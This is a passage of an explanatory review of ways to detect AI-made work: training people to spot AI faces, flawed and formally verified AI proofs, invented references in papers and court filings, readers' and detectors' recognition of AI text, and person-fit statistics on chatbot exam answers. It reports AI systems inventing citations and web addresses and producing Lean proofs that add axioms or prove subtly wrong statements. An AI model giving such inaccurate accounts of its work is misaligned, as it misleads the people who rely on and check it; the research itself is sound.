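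Most of the improvement was on the faces from StyleGAN2. People caught 25% of these before training and 63% after. Before training, they already caught 89% of the faces from the other generator, which worked by removing noise. This comparison is rough because each person saw only a handful of each kind.

### Teaching people to notice regularity

AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) had 45 people rate faces on these six qualities and left out the errors altogether.

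In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues told participants which of about a hundred faces were AI, but never how the six qualities differed between AI and human faces. Participants had to work that out for themselves. The training took about an hour, and participants took tests before and after it with faces they had not seen in training.

In one test, participants had to find the AI face among three, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 40% before training to 80% after it. Under the standard model of such choices, this would correspond to a rise from about 57% to 88% in a test with two faces. Every participant improved, and a few came close to 100%. Their confidence also matched their accuracy after training, which it had not done before. This matters as much as the gain in accuracy, since someone who knows which faces are doubtful can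 ask for other evidence about them.

The researchers found that taking the test twice did not by itself explain the gain. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada got equally strong results, and the training also worked online. The result surprised at least some of the people involved. In February 2026, ANU's statement on the overconfidence study had suggested that the skill was not easy to learn. Five months later, the university announced the training in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026).

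### What a few examples can do

Both kinds of training gave people labelled examples, and examples alone may teach a good deal. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people on RRDataset, which covers much more than faces. One group judged scenes from everyday life, and the other judged more sensitive subjects, such as wars, disasters, politics and medicine. Some pictures were originals, some had passed several times through messaging apps and social networks, and some were photographs or scans of a printout or a screen.

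Participants judged 120 pictures, looked at a few labelled examples, and then took a second test. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 73.3% on everyday scenes and from 54.5% to 64.5% on the sensitive subjects. Participants caught 56% of the AI pictures, up from 42%, and became slightly better at recognising real ones. The likelihood ratio of an accusation therefore rose from about 1.9 to 3.1. No group took both tests without seeing the examples, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

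Participants were less confident about degraded pictures. They felt somewhat or very certain about 52% of the original pictures, 38% of those that had passed through apps, and 23% of those that had been printed or displayed and then captured again. Accuracy also fell by about 14 points on each kind of degraded picture.

Participants seem to have been less aware of their own leanings. In the group that saw sensitive subjects, 89% said they leaned towards "AI" when they couldn't decide. Yet the group had answered "AI" only about 30% of the time, although half of the pictures were AI-generated. Li and colleagues take the replies as a sign of a crisis of trust, but the group's answers during the test suggest that they were still fairly trusting.

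### Why did regularity work better than errors?

The table compares the main results. For Gray and colleagues, the two scores come from different people.

| Training | Without or before | With or after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues: errors, ordinary people, two faces | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| Gray and colleagues: errors, super-recognisers, two faces | 54% | 64% | 50% |
| Rehman and colleagues: errors, one face | 67% | 71% | 50% |
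| Li and colleagues: labelled examples, everyday scenes | 65% | 73% | 50% |
| Dawel and colleagues: six qualities, three faces | 40% | 80% | 33% |

The comparison is unfair to error-hunting in the amount of training. Gray and colleagues trained people for five minutes on 16 faces, while Dawel and colleagues trained them for an hour on about a hundred. Some of the larger gain probably came from the extra practice. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give two groups the same labelled faces for the same length of time and have one group rate the six qualities while the other looked for errors.

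Still, the choice of clue probably mattered. Learning to spot crooked teeth doesn't help with a face that has perfect ones, and people who use AI faces for fraud can discard pictures with visible faults. The six qualities belong to the whole face, so they remain in the pictures that are kept. According to Scientific American, none of these qualities is necessarily suspicious by itself, and the impression comes from all of them together, much as Beazley identified vase painters by combinations of habits.

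People could also see the relevant differences before any training. Dawel and colleagues report that people judge qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness reliably but often misinterpret them, taking unusual features as a sign that a face is fake when real faces are more likely to have them. The training may therefore have needed to change only what people concluded from impressions they already had, which would explain how an hour was enough to double their accuracy.

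These results are evidence against treating uneven skill as a general sign of machine-made work. When someone has removed the flawed pictures, a generated portrait may have no weak part, and its lack of unusual features gives it away. In a real photograph, a crooked tooth or a lopsided smile belongs to the person and isn't the photographer's mistake, so viewers who treat every irregularity as a mistake will tend to take real faces for generated ones. Rehman and colleagues taught their participants that an asymmetrical face might be a sign of AI, but Dawel and colleagues found that AI faces were more symmetrical than real ones. The bad advice may partly explain why the trained group in Rehman's experiment wrongly judged so many real faces to be AI.

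It isn't known how far the lesson about regularity extends. StyleGAN3 dates from 2021, makes only pictures of the kind it was trained on, and works differently from the generators that most people now use. Dawel and colleagues have not shown that their training works on faces from other generators, for older people or children, or after some time has passed. The generators that Alvero and colleagues tested also made faces more attractive than real ones, as did the commercial service that supplied Sulimani and colleagues' faces, so at least one of the six qualities, attractiveness, may carry over. But Clare Sutherland, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that only some first impressions help and others mislead.

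The three-face test also doesn't measure how often people would judge a real face to be fake when they see it alone, which is the mistake that matters most to anyone accused of using a fake photograph. Every set contained an AI face, so participants could succeed by choosing the most regular one and never had to say that all three were real. Outside the test, people usually see a profile picture with nothing to compare it to. Some real people have very symmetrical and attractive faces, and viewers who have learned to distrust those qualities will probably suspect them more often.

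## Does the mismatch show in writing, proofs and other expert work?

Mathematical proofs show the mismatch clearly. In 2025, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that even flawed AI proofs often looked perfect on the surface. Their errors were subtle but, once he spotted them, "really stupid", and he thought no human would have made them. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he believed that AI lacked a mathematical sense of smell, the intuition that warns a mathematician of a bad argument before anyone finds the mistake.

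Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, explain why this sense works on human proofs. Mathematicians with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs whose errors others can repair, while those without it usually leave enough superficial faults to make a reader suspicious before checking any steps. How well a human proof is written is therefore usually a clue to the quality of its reasoning. AI models break this link because their developers train them to produce text that resembles correct proofs. Klowden and Tao give the example of an otherwise polished argument that takes all odd numbers to be prime, although mathematicians learn very early that 9 is not.

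### What computer checking leaves unchecked

Tao's description no longer fits the best AI mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems. These proofs use a formal language such as Lean. A program accepts them only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so it would reject a claim that all odd numbers are prime.

The program checks the reasoning, but not whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version allows zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the program will certify a proof that Fermat's last theorem is false.

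In February 2026 Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI system wrote the proof and no Lean expert supervised it. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three, which could amount to assuming the hard part. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so an added axiom is fairly easy to find. An error in the statement is harder to catch because somebody has to compare the statement with what mathematicians mean, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

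These faults are weaker evidence of a machine than the foolish errors of 2025, because a careful person translating a theorem into Lean can also forget to exclude zero. The skill is still uneven, since the reasoning is perfect but the statement is wrong.

Klowden and Tao also expect some AI proofs to be correct but "odorless", with little insight into why the result holds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs that contained redundant or inexplicable steps. People usually explain their strategy as they write, so they rarely produce flawless logic with no visible plan. The difference is one of degree, since some mathematicians write very terse proofs.

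### Invented references

The clearest careless error in scholarly and legal writing is a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Readers can disagree about whether an argument is thin, but they can check whether a cited article exists. Scholars have always got titles and page numbers wrong, but they have seldom cited a nonexistent article complete with authors, title and journal, because people usually cite things they have at least seen mentioned.

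Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. The researchers searched for each reference's title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Because some real works always fail to turn up, through typing errors or gaps in the databases, they took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

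By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues think that authors accepted suggestions from a language model without checking them all. These authors also tended to be less experienced, and had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv than comparable authors. Someone who knows a field's literature is more likely to notice an invented reference.

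In many sciences the last author on a paper is the most senior. Real reference lists reflect this, but Zhao and colleagues found the pattern 12 percentage points weaker in invented references. Like Greenhalgh's Assyrian inscription, which looked right to anyone who couldn't read it, the invented author lists look real but reflect less of how research groups order their names.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. They found a reference to a nonexistent paper in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives their total as 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

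Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 nonexistent references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's group found in more than three years. One likely reason is that, as Practical Neurology notes, Topaz's group excluded references without PubMed identifiers. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit probably missed many. It also couldn't determine whether the cause was AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills, which are businesses that sell scientific papers.

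Topaz's figures still allow a rough estimate. If no AI was involved in 2023, and human fraud and carelessness continued at the same rate, they would account for only about a tenth of the papers with invented references in early 2026. An invented reference is therefore strong evidence that a machine supplied at least that reference, unless human fraud has grown a great deal. It is much weaker evidence that a machine wrote the rest of the paper. Because so few papers contain invented references, finding none in a paper is almost no evidence either way.

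Smaller studies also found steep increases. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained an invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

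Courts have had the same problem since at least 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. The database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 the following May. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 by mid-November 2026. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but in April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities.

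These totals can't show how reliably invented cases indicate AI use. Many of Charlotin's entries list the AI tool only as "Implied", which suggests that courts often inferred AI use from the invented cases themselves. The courts were probably right in most instances, but the database doesn't test the inference.

### Does searching help?

Search should reduce invented references, because a model that looks up its sources doesn't have to remember them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it.

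The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. Agents that search many times and write long reports invented 10.7% of their addresses overall, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. But OpenAI's research agent invented only 3.5%, so a high rate isn't inevitable in long reports.

Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. Systems with search seem to do much better, though getting a web address right is different from getting a scholarly reference right. Yet the number of invented references in published papers has kept rising. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024 and suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed. The number of errors can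 rise even as the error rate falls if far more people use the tools.

Checking web addresses worked better than search alone. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had rejected. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

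Specialised legal tools make these errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found them in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research systems that retrieve documents. Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 include filings with invented cases where the listed tool is LexisNexis or CoCounsel, both sold for legal research. In England, a prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search.

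Checking that a source exists doesn't show that it supports the claim. Charlotin also records filings that attribute false quotations to real cases or misrepresent what those cases say. Checking the reference list doesn't catch these faults, much as Lean doesn't catch a badly translated theorem. They are also weaker signs of machine-made work, since people misquoted and misread their sources long before chatbots existed.

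### How well do readers recognise machine-written text?

Readers are generally bad at recognizing AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI work from human work. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100% but was mostly near chance. Of the 24 estimates for text, only 2 were clearly above 50%, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices.

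People often judge an author's ability from writing such as application statements, student essays and academic manuscripts. On average, evaluators could tell whether such texts were written by AI or a person 58% of the time. Trainee teachers were right 49.9% of the time on school essays, and experienced surgeons were right 54% of the time on full-length manuscripts in their own field. Evaluators in several studies also rated the AI documents higher. Ramos concludes that well-written prose was never a good measure of an applicant's suitability, since some applicants could always pay for an editor.

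The review probably makes readers look slightly worse than they are. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each reader judged. By that method, a study with 20 readers has to find about 72% accuracy for its result to count as better than chance. Averages also hide the few readers who do very well.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paired magazine and newspaper articles with AI articles written from the same titles and subtitles, and paid freelancers to judge them and explain each verdict. Four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing correctly labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones. Their AI labels therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Five freelancers who often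 used the models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled 3.3% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 28.

Inexperienced readers were almost as confident as experienced readers, averaging 4.03 against 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. A teacher weighing a colleague's opinion would therefore learn more from how often the colleague writes with a chatbot than from how certain the colleague sounds.

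The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or had told the model to disguise. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. However, one reader caught none of the 30 disguised articles, because they took contractions and slang for signs of a human writer.

The sample was only five people, but the researchers found the first by chance and recruited the other four for their similar experience. All four did well on the first batch, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The AI articles came from 2024 models, though, and readers may find articles from later models harder to identify.

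### Which clues did the good readers use?

The experienced readers mainly noticed habits. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, including words such as "testament" and "crucial" that models of the time overused. They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9%, including lists of exactly three items and the pattern "not only … but also". Some noticed that all the quoted experts sounded alike. One reader noticed the names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

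About a quarter of the explanations mentioned grammar, usually because the AI articles had no mistakes. Human articles, even from professional publications, contained more small slips. The inexperienced readers thought AI articles had more mistakes, and they also took any unusual word as a sign of AI, an error that counts against people who write well. Russell and colleagues left factual accuracy out of their analysis because it did not seem an important clue for these readers.

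Few of these clues involve uneven skill. Frequent use of "crucial" isn't a weakness beside a strength, and flawless grammar is the kind of regularity that helped reveal AI faces. Originality, mentioned in 23.7% of explanations, comes closest. Readers found the AI articles correct but safe and unsurprising, and occasionally absurd when they tried to be creative, as with penguins that "stand on their own flippers". But human writers with perfect grammar and no original ideas are not rare, so dullness is a weak clue unless the vocabulary also suggests AI.

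### Typographic habits

A detector can identify machine text from its punctuation and spacing, without judging its quality. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that measures 97 typographic features, such as long dashes, bold type, blank lines and the way a text sets out formulas, and doesn't use the meaning of the words. The researchers tested it on text from 17 language models released between December 2022 and May 2026, with human posts from question-and-answer sites and Reddit for comparison.

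They measured the detector's success by the chance that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. On this measure, guessing gets 0.5, a perfect detector gets 1, and theirs averaged 0.983. Five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains bold type or a long dash, were enough to reach 0.75. Without the information from spaces and line breaks, the full detector reached 0.889.

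These features are the closest thing in text to the habits that Morelli's painters kept without noticing. Tuning a model to follow instructions seems to strengthen them. In five families of models, tuning raised the average score from 0.771 to 0.917 with spacing removed. The newest models were also easier to recognise by typography than the oldest, but harder to recognise with detectors that rely on how predictable the words are.

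The test compared raw model output with informal posts that people typed into a web page. Editors apply typographic rules to published articles, so the difference would probably be smaller in those. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can defeat the detector by cleaning up the formatting, and that it should never be the only evidence against a person.

Different companies' models also have different habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models to say which company's model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In their explanations, they often mentioned punctuation habits that no skilled editor would call errors of competence, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly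 and straight quotation marks.

### Human ideas in machine prose

Many texts now have more than one maker. A nurse might give a chatbot detailed notes on a problem in her ward and ask for a report. The observations are hers but the chatbot wrote the sentences, so the report may be much stronger in knowledge than in prose. This unevenness comes from a division of labour, as it did in Renaissance workshops. A student with nothing to say can use the same chatbot to produce equally good sentences, and then the prose will be better than the content.

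Researchers have begun to ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order. Another AI model reduces each document to an outline, and the paper's detector, also called IdeaLens, analyzes only that outline.

To test IdeaLens, the researchers had AI models write documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens labelled 94.9% of the documents as having AI ideas when the models received only a topic, but 6.8% when they received a full human outline. Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies text by its wording, still labelled 92.4% of the documents written from full outlines as AI. The researchers also had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories from the outlines of AI stories. IdeaLens attributed 68% of these to AI, and Pangram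 8%.

Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose AI models both questions about 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Three leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, were right about the prose 94–95% of the time and about the ideas 89–90% of the time. IdeaLens scored 87% on ideas. The table shows results for two models on a smaller sample of 860 documents.

| Ideas | Prose | Fable 5.2 right about prose | Fable 5.2 right about ideas | GPT-6.1 Sol right about prose | GPT-6.1 Sol right about ideas |
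|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% | 98.6% | 91.3% |
| Human | AI | 81.2% | 99.3% | 79.6% | 96.6% |
| AI | Human | 100% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% |

When judging prose, the models made most of their errors on texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. This is partly because the benchmark counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. The figures in the last row are less certain because they come from only the 50 stories written from AI outlines.

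Gemini 4 Carbon rarely mistook human prose for AI prose, making this error on only one of 9,687 fully human documents. It judged 0.5% of 812 news articles published after the models' release to have AI prose, though some of those articles may have contained AI text. The skill is recent, as GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged 55% of the prose and 54% of the ideas on the smaller sample.

These detectors judge ideas and prose separately, so they can succeed without detecting any clash between the two. Desai and colleagues found that the models treated hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, morals stated outright as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots. When it argued this about AI prose with human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

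IdeaLens did pick up something close to Ilzo's complaint about "Ancient Gate", that the ornament was just as dense where the design made no sense. Rajendhran and colleagues examined 90,000 of its judgements on single items in outlines. It leaned towards AI when an item gave numbers or methods without the context needed to check them, or claimed more than its evidence supported. It leaned towards a human author when an item named a source readers could look up, or discussed drawbacks and unsolved problems. But IdeaLens doesn't look up sources, so it could presumably mistake an invented one for a sign of a human author.

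## Can an uneven profile be measured?

Exam designers can measure an uneven profile by calculating how surprising a person's particular set of right and wrong answers would be for someone of the same overall ability. Researchers have used this method to distinguish chatbots' answer sheets from students', and it worked fairly well on chatbots from 2022 to 2024. But the method relies on wrong answers, and the newest chatbots give few on ordinary exams.

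### How surprising is a set of answers?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest, the Rasch model, only the difference between the two matters:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

Here *P* is the chance of a right answer, *θ* (theta) is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%. The formula doesn't depend on who the test-taker is, and *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) uses it for both people and AI systems answering the same questions.

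If the model is right, a person who can answer hard questions should usually get the easy ones too. A person-fit statistic is a number that measures how unlikely a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their overall ability. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes one called l_z as among the most popular. To calculate it, take the chance of each answer the person actually gave, right or wrong, and add up the natural logarithms of those chances. This sum is the log-likelihood, and it is lower for more surprising answers. Then compare it with what the model expects:

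l_z = (observed log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

Suppose a test has five questions with difficulties from −2 to 2, and two people of ability 0 take it. Both get three right.

| Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | right | wrong |
| −1 | 73% | right | wrong |
| 0 | 50% | right | right |
| 1 | 27% | wrong | right |
| 2 | 12% | wrong | right |

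The chance of Anna's answers is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 21%, and the chance of Boris's is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.12, or about 1 in 1,950. Anna's pattern is e⁶, or about 403, times as likely. In the Rasch model this ratio would be the same at any other ability, because Anna and Boris have the same number of right answers.

The log-likelihoods are −1.57 for Anna and −7.57 for Boris. The average log-likelihood over all 32 possible answer sheets, each weighted by how often it would occur, is −2.59, with a standard deviation of 1.11. So Anna's l_z is (−1.57 + 2.59) / 1.11, or about +0.9, and Boris's is about −4.5. A negative l_z means that the answers are odder than expected. Anna's value is the highest possible on this test, since people of ability 0 usually miss an easy question or get a hard one right.

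Five questions are far too few for a real test. People often compare l_z to a bell curve, which would put a value as low as Boris's at about one in 280,000 people. On this test it would occur in about one in 1,000, so the bell curve makes his value look nearly 300 times as rare as it is. *Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics* explains that the bell curve is exact only if the test has infinitely many questions and the examiner knows the person's true ability.

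Examiners never know a test-taker's true ability, so they estimate it from the same answers they are checking. The estimate shifts to fit those answers, which makes odd patterns look a little less odd. As a result, l_z varies less than the bell curve implies, and examiners who use the usual cutoffs flag fewer people than they intended. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001 that works for long tests. Sinharay's paper gives a simpler derivation, in which the corrected standard deviation leaves out the variation that the ability estimate absorbs.

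A low value also doesn't show what caused it. *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a help page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, lists typical answer patterns on a 16-question test and the usual diagnosis of each. An ordinary pattern has an outfit statistic of about 1. Missing only the easiest of the questions within reach gives 3.8, and the diagnosis is carelessness. A lucky correct answer to the hardest question also gives 3.8. A pattern like Boris's, with only the hardest questions right, gives 12.6, and the diagnosis is that somebody coded the answers wrongly. Before chatbots, a data-entry mistake was more likely to produce such a sheet than any way of thinking was.

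### Can examiners pick out a chatbot's answer sheet?

In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (2024), Ben Sorenson, a machine-learning engineer, and Kenneth Hanson, a chemist at Florida State University, tried to measure an uneven profile. They gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 questions from five semesters of exams and compared its answers with those of past students. Inside Higher Ed reports that they used ChatGPT 3.5, the version available in late 2022.

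Neither the average score nor the ordinary fit statistics identified the chatbot. Sorenson and Hanson got much better results by fixing the ability scale on questions with high success rates and then fitting all the results again. This makes a chatbot's profile stand out because chatbots tend to miss some of the easy questions, which makes their ability look low and their right answers to hard questions very surprising.

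When they set the threshold low enough to catch every ChatGPT answer sheet, the false-positive rate was below 10% on most of the 20 exams. If 10 of 200 students used ChatGPT on such an exam, the method would catch all ten, but at a false-positive rate just under 10% it would also flag up to 19 of the 190 honest students, so only about one accusation in three would be right. Florida State University's press release, *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, quotes Hanson as giving a false-positive rate of "almost zero". That may describe the best exams, but it is a much stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract.

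Sorenson and Hanson also report the area under the curve, or AUC, which Zhang and colleagues used for their typographic detector. The curve shows how the hit rate rises with the false-positive rate as the examiner lowers the threshold. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Sorenson and Hanson got more than 0.9 on nearly all the exams.

Press accounts exaggerated how uneven the chatbot's profile was. Inside Higher Ed says that ChatGPT got nearly every difficult question right and nearly every easy one wrong, but the university says only that this sometimes happened on repeated attempts. If it had been typical, ChatGPT's answer sheets would have looked like Boris's, and ordinary fit statistics would have been enough to detect them at once. Hanson doubted that the method was worth an individual teacher's effort, since each exam has to go through the program six times. He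 thought testing companies were more likely to use it.

Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tested newer chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and a 20-question mathematics section from a university entrance exam, with answers from more than 4,800 people. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took both tests 20 times, as if 20 students had cheated with each one.

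They used four person-fit statistics that don't need the Rasch formula. The simplest, called G, counts the pairs of questions in which the test-taker got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. Anna's G is 0. Boris's is 6, the highest possible for three right answers out of five, because he got the three hardest questions right and the two easiest wrong. The other three statistics adjust for the number of right answers or the size of the gaps in difficulty.

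When chatbots made up 5% of the test-takers, they had significantly odder patterns than the students in all 24 comparisons (two tests, three chatbots, four statistics). The paper compares groups and gives no false-positive rates, but its results imply an AUC of more than 0.9 for chemistry and about 0.8 to 0.9 for the entrance exam. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because twenty attempts by the same chatbot at the same test resemble one another far more than attempts by twenty students do. The sample is effectively three chatbots on two exams.

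The chatbots also differed from one another, and which one stood out depended on the exam. Examiners who learned to recognise ChatGPT's profile in chemistry couldn't assume that work a student had done with Gemini would have the same profile.

The differences shrank as chatbots made up a larger share of the test-takers. When that share reached 25%, one of the statistics no longer separated any chatbot from the students on either test. G performed best, and still separated ChatGPT on both tests and Claude in chemistry. Part of the loss came from the smaller sample, because the researchers kept the 20 chatbot runs but reduced the students from 380 to 60. The more basic problem is that these statistics rank questions by how many test-takers got them right, so when many test-takers are chatbots, their strengths and weaknesses affect which questions count as easy. An examiner could avoid this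 by using difficulties from years before students had chatbots.

### Which questions separate students from chatbots?

An examiner can also look for the questions that cause the difference. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applies a method that test designers use to find unfair questions. If a mathematics question contains difficult English, second-language students will miss it more often than other students who do equally well on the rest of the test. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call this differential item functioning. In the study, chatbots are the group that a question might put at a disadvantage or an advantage.

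They used the chemistry test and a 40-question version of the entrance exam section, and ran six chatbots 20 times each. Three were the older models from the previous study, and the others were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each question, they fitted a curve that predicted the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's score on all the other questions. They then checked whether letting the curve differ for chatbots improved the prediction.

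To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times on each exam with 60 randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. Any flag in these runs had to be a mistake. The curve-fitting method flagged no questions on the entrance exam. In chemistry it flagged three questions in more than 10% of the runs, and all three were poor questions whose results had little connection with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend leaving such questions out. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which is simpler and more widely used, gave false alarms on many more questions.

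These are six of the chemistry questions that the curve-fitting method flagged, with the raw scores of both groups.

| What the question required | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a schematic diagram of a solution (question 6) | 92% | 48% |
| Reading a schematic diagram of a solution (question 7) | 97% | 67% |
| Seeing what "under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes | 78% | 37% |
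| Following a solution through several changes | 43% | 92% |
| Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| Working out which substance gains electrons | 37% | 80% |

The last of these was the hardest question on the test for students, while question 7 was among the easiest. The chatbots therefore had an uneven profile by human standards, which fits the earlier finding that their errors didn't follow what humans find difficult. Yet the two groups had similar overall success rates, so a teacher who saw only the totals would not have noticed the unevenness.

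Two chemistry experts thought the differences arose because chatbots avoided the misconceptions that trap students, such as the belief that salt consists of atoms, but had trouble with diagrams, implied meanings and long calculations. The explanation about diagrams is plausible, but the one about long calculations is shakier, because the question about following a solution also took several steps and the chatbots did much better on it than the students. Like the artists in Ha and colleagues' study, the experts also knew the answer, here which group each question favoured, before they explained it.

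The figures also mix two generations of chatbots. The newer models clustered at high scores on both exams, so most of the errors in the table probably came from the older ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that some questions may have been in the newer models' training data, but this matters less to a teacher than the fact that fewer questions now separate the groups.

### Is the profile uneven, or does the test mix two skills?

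The Rasch model gives each person a single ability. If a test measures two skills, people who are much better at one will look odd even though nothing is wrong. Suppose half of a language exam covers grammar and half covers poetry. A good grammarian who never reads poems may miss easy poetry questions and get hard grammar questions right. The Rasch model will give those answers a low probability, although they are predictable from the person's two skills. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that a single ability is often not enough to explain people's or machines' answers.

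*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found a case of this in HarmBench, a test of whether AI models refuse harmful requests. When the analysis gave each model one overall score, 13 of 398 questions seemed to work differently for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. When it scored three types of question separately, only one still did. Most of the apparent differences between the companies came from combining questions that measured different things into one score.

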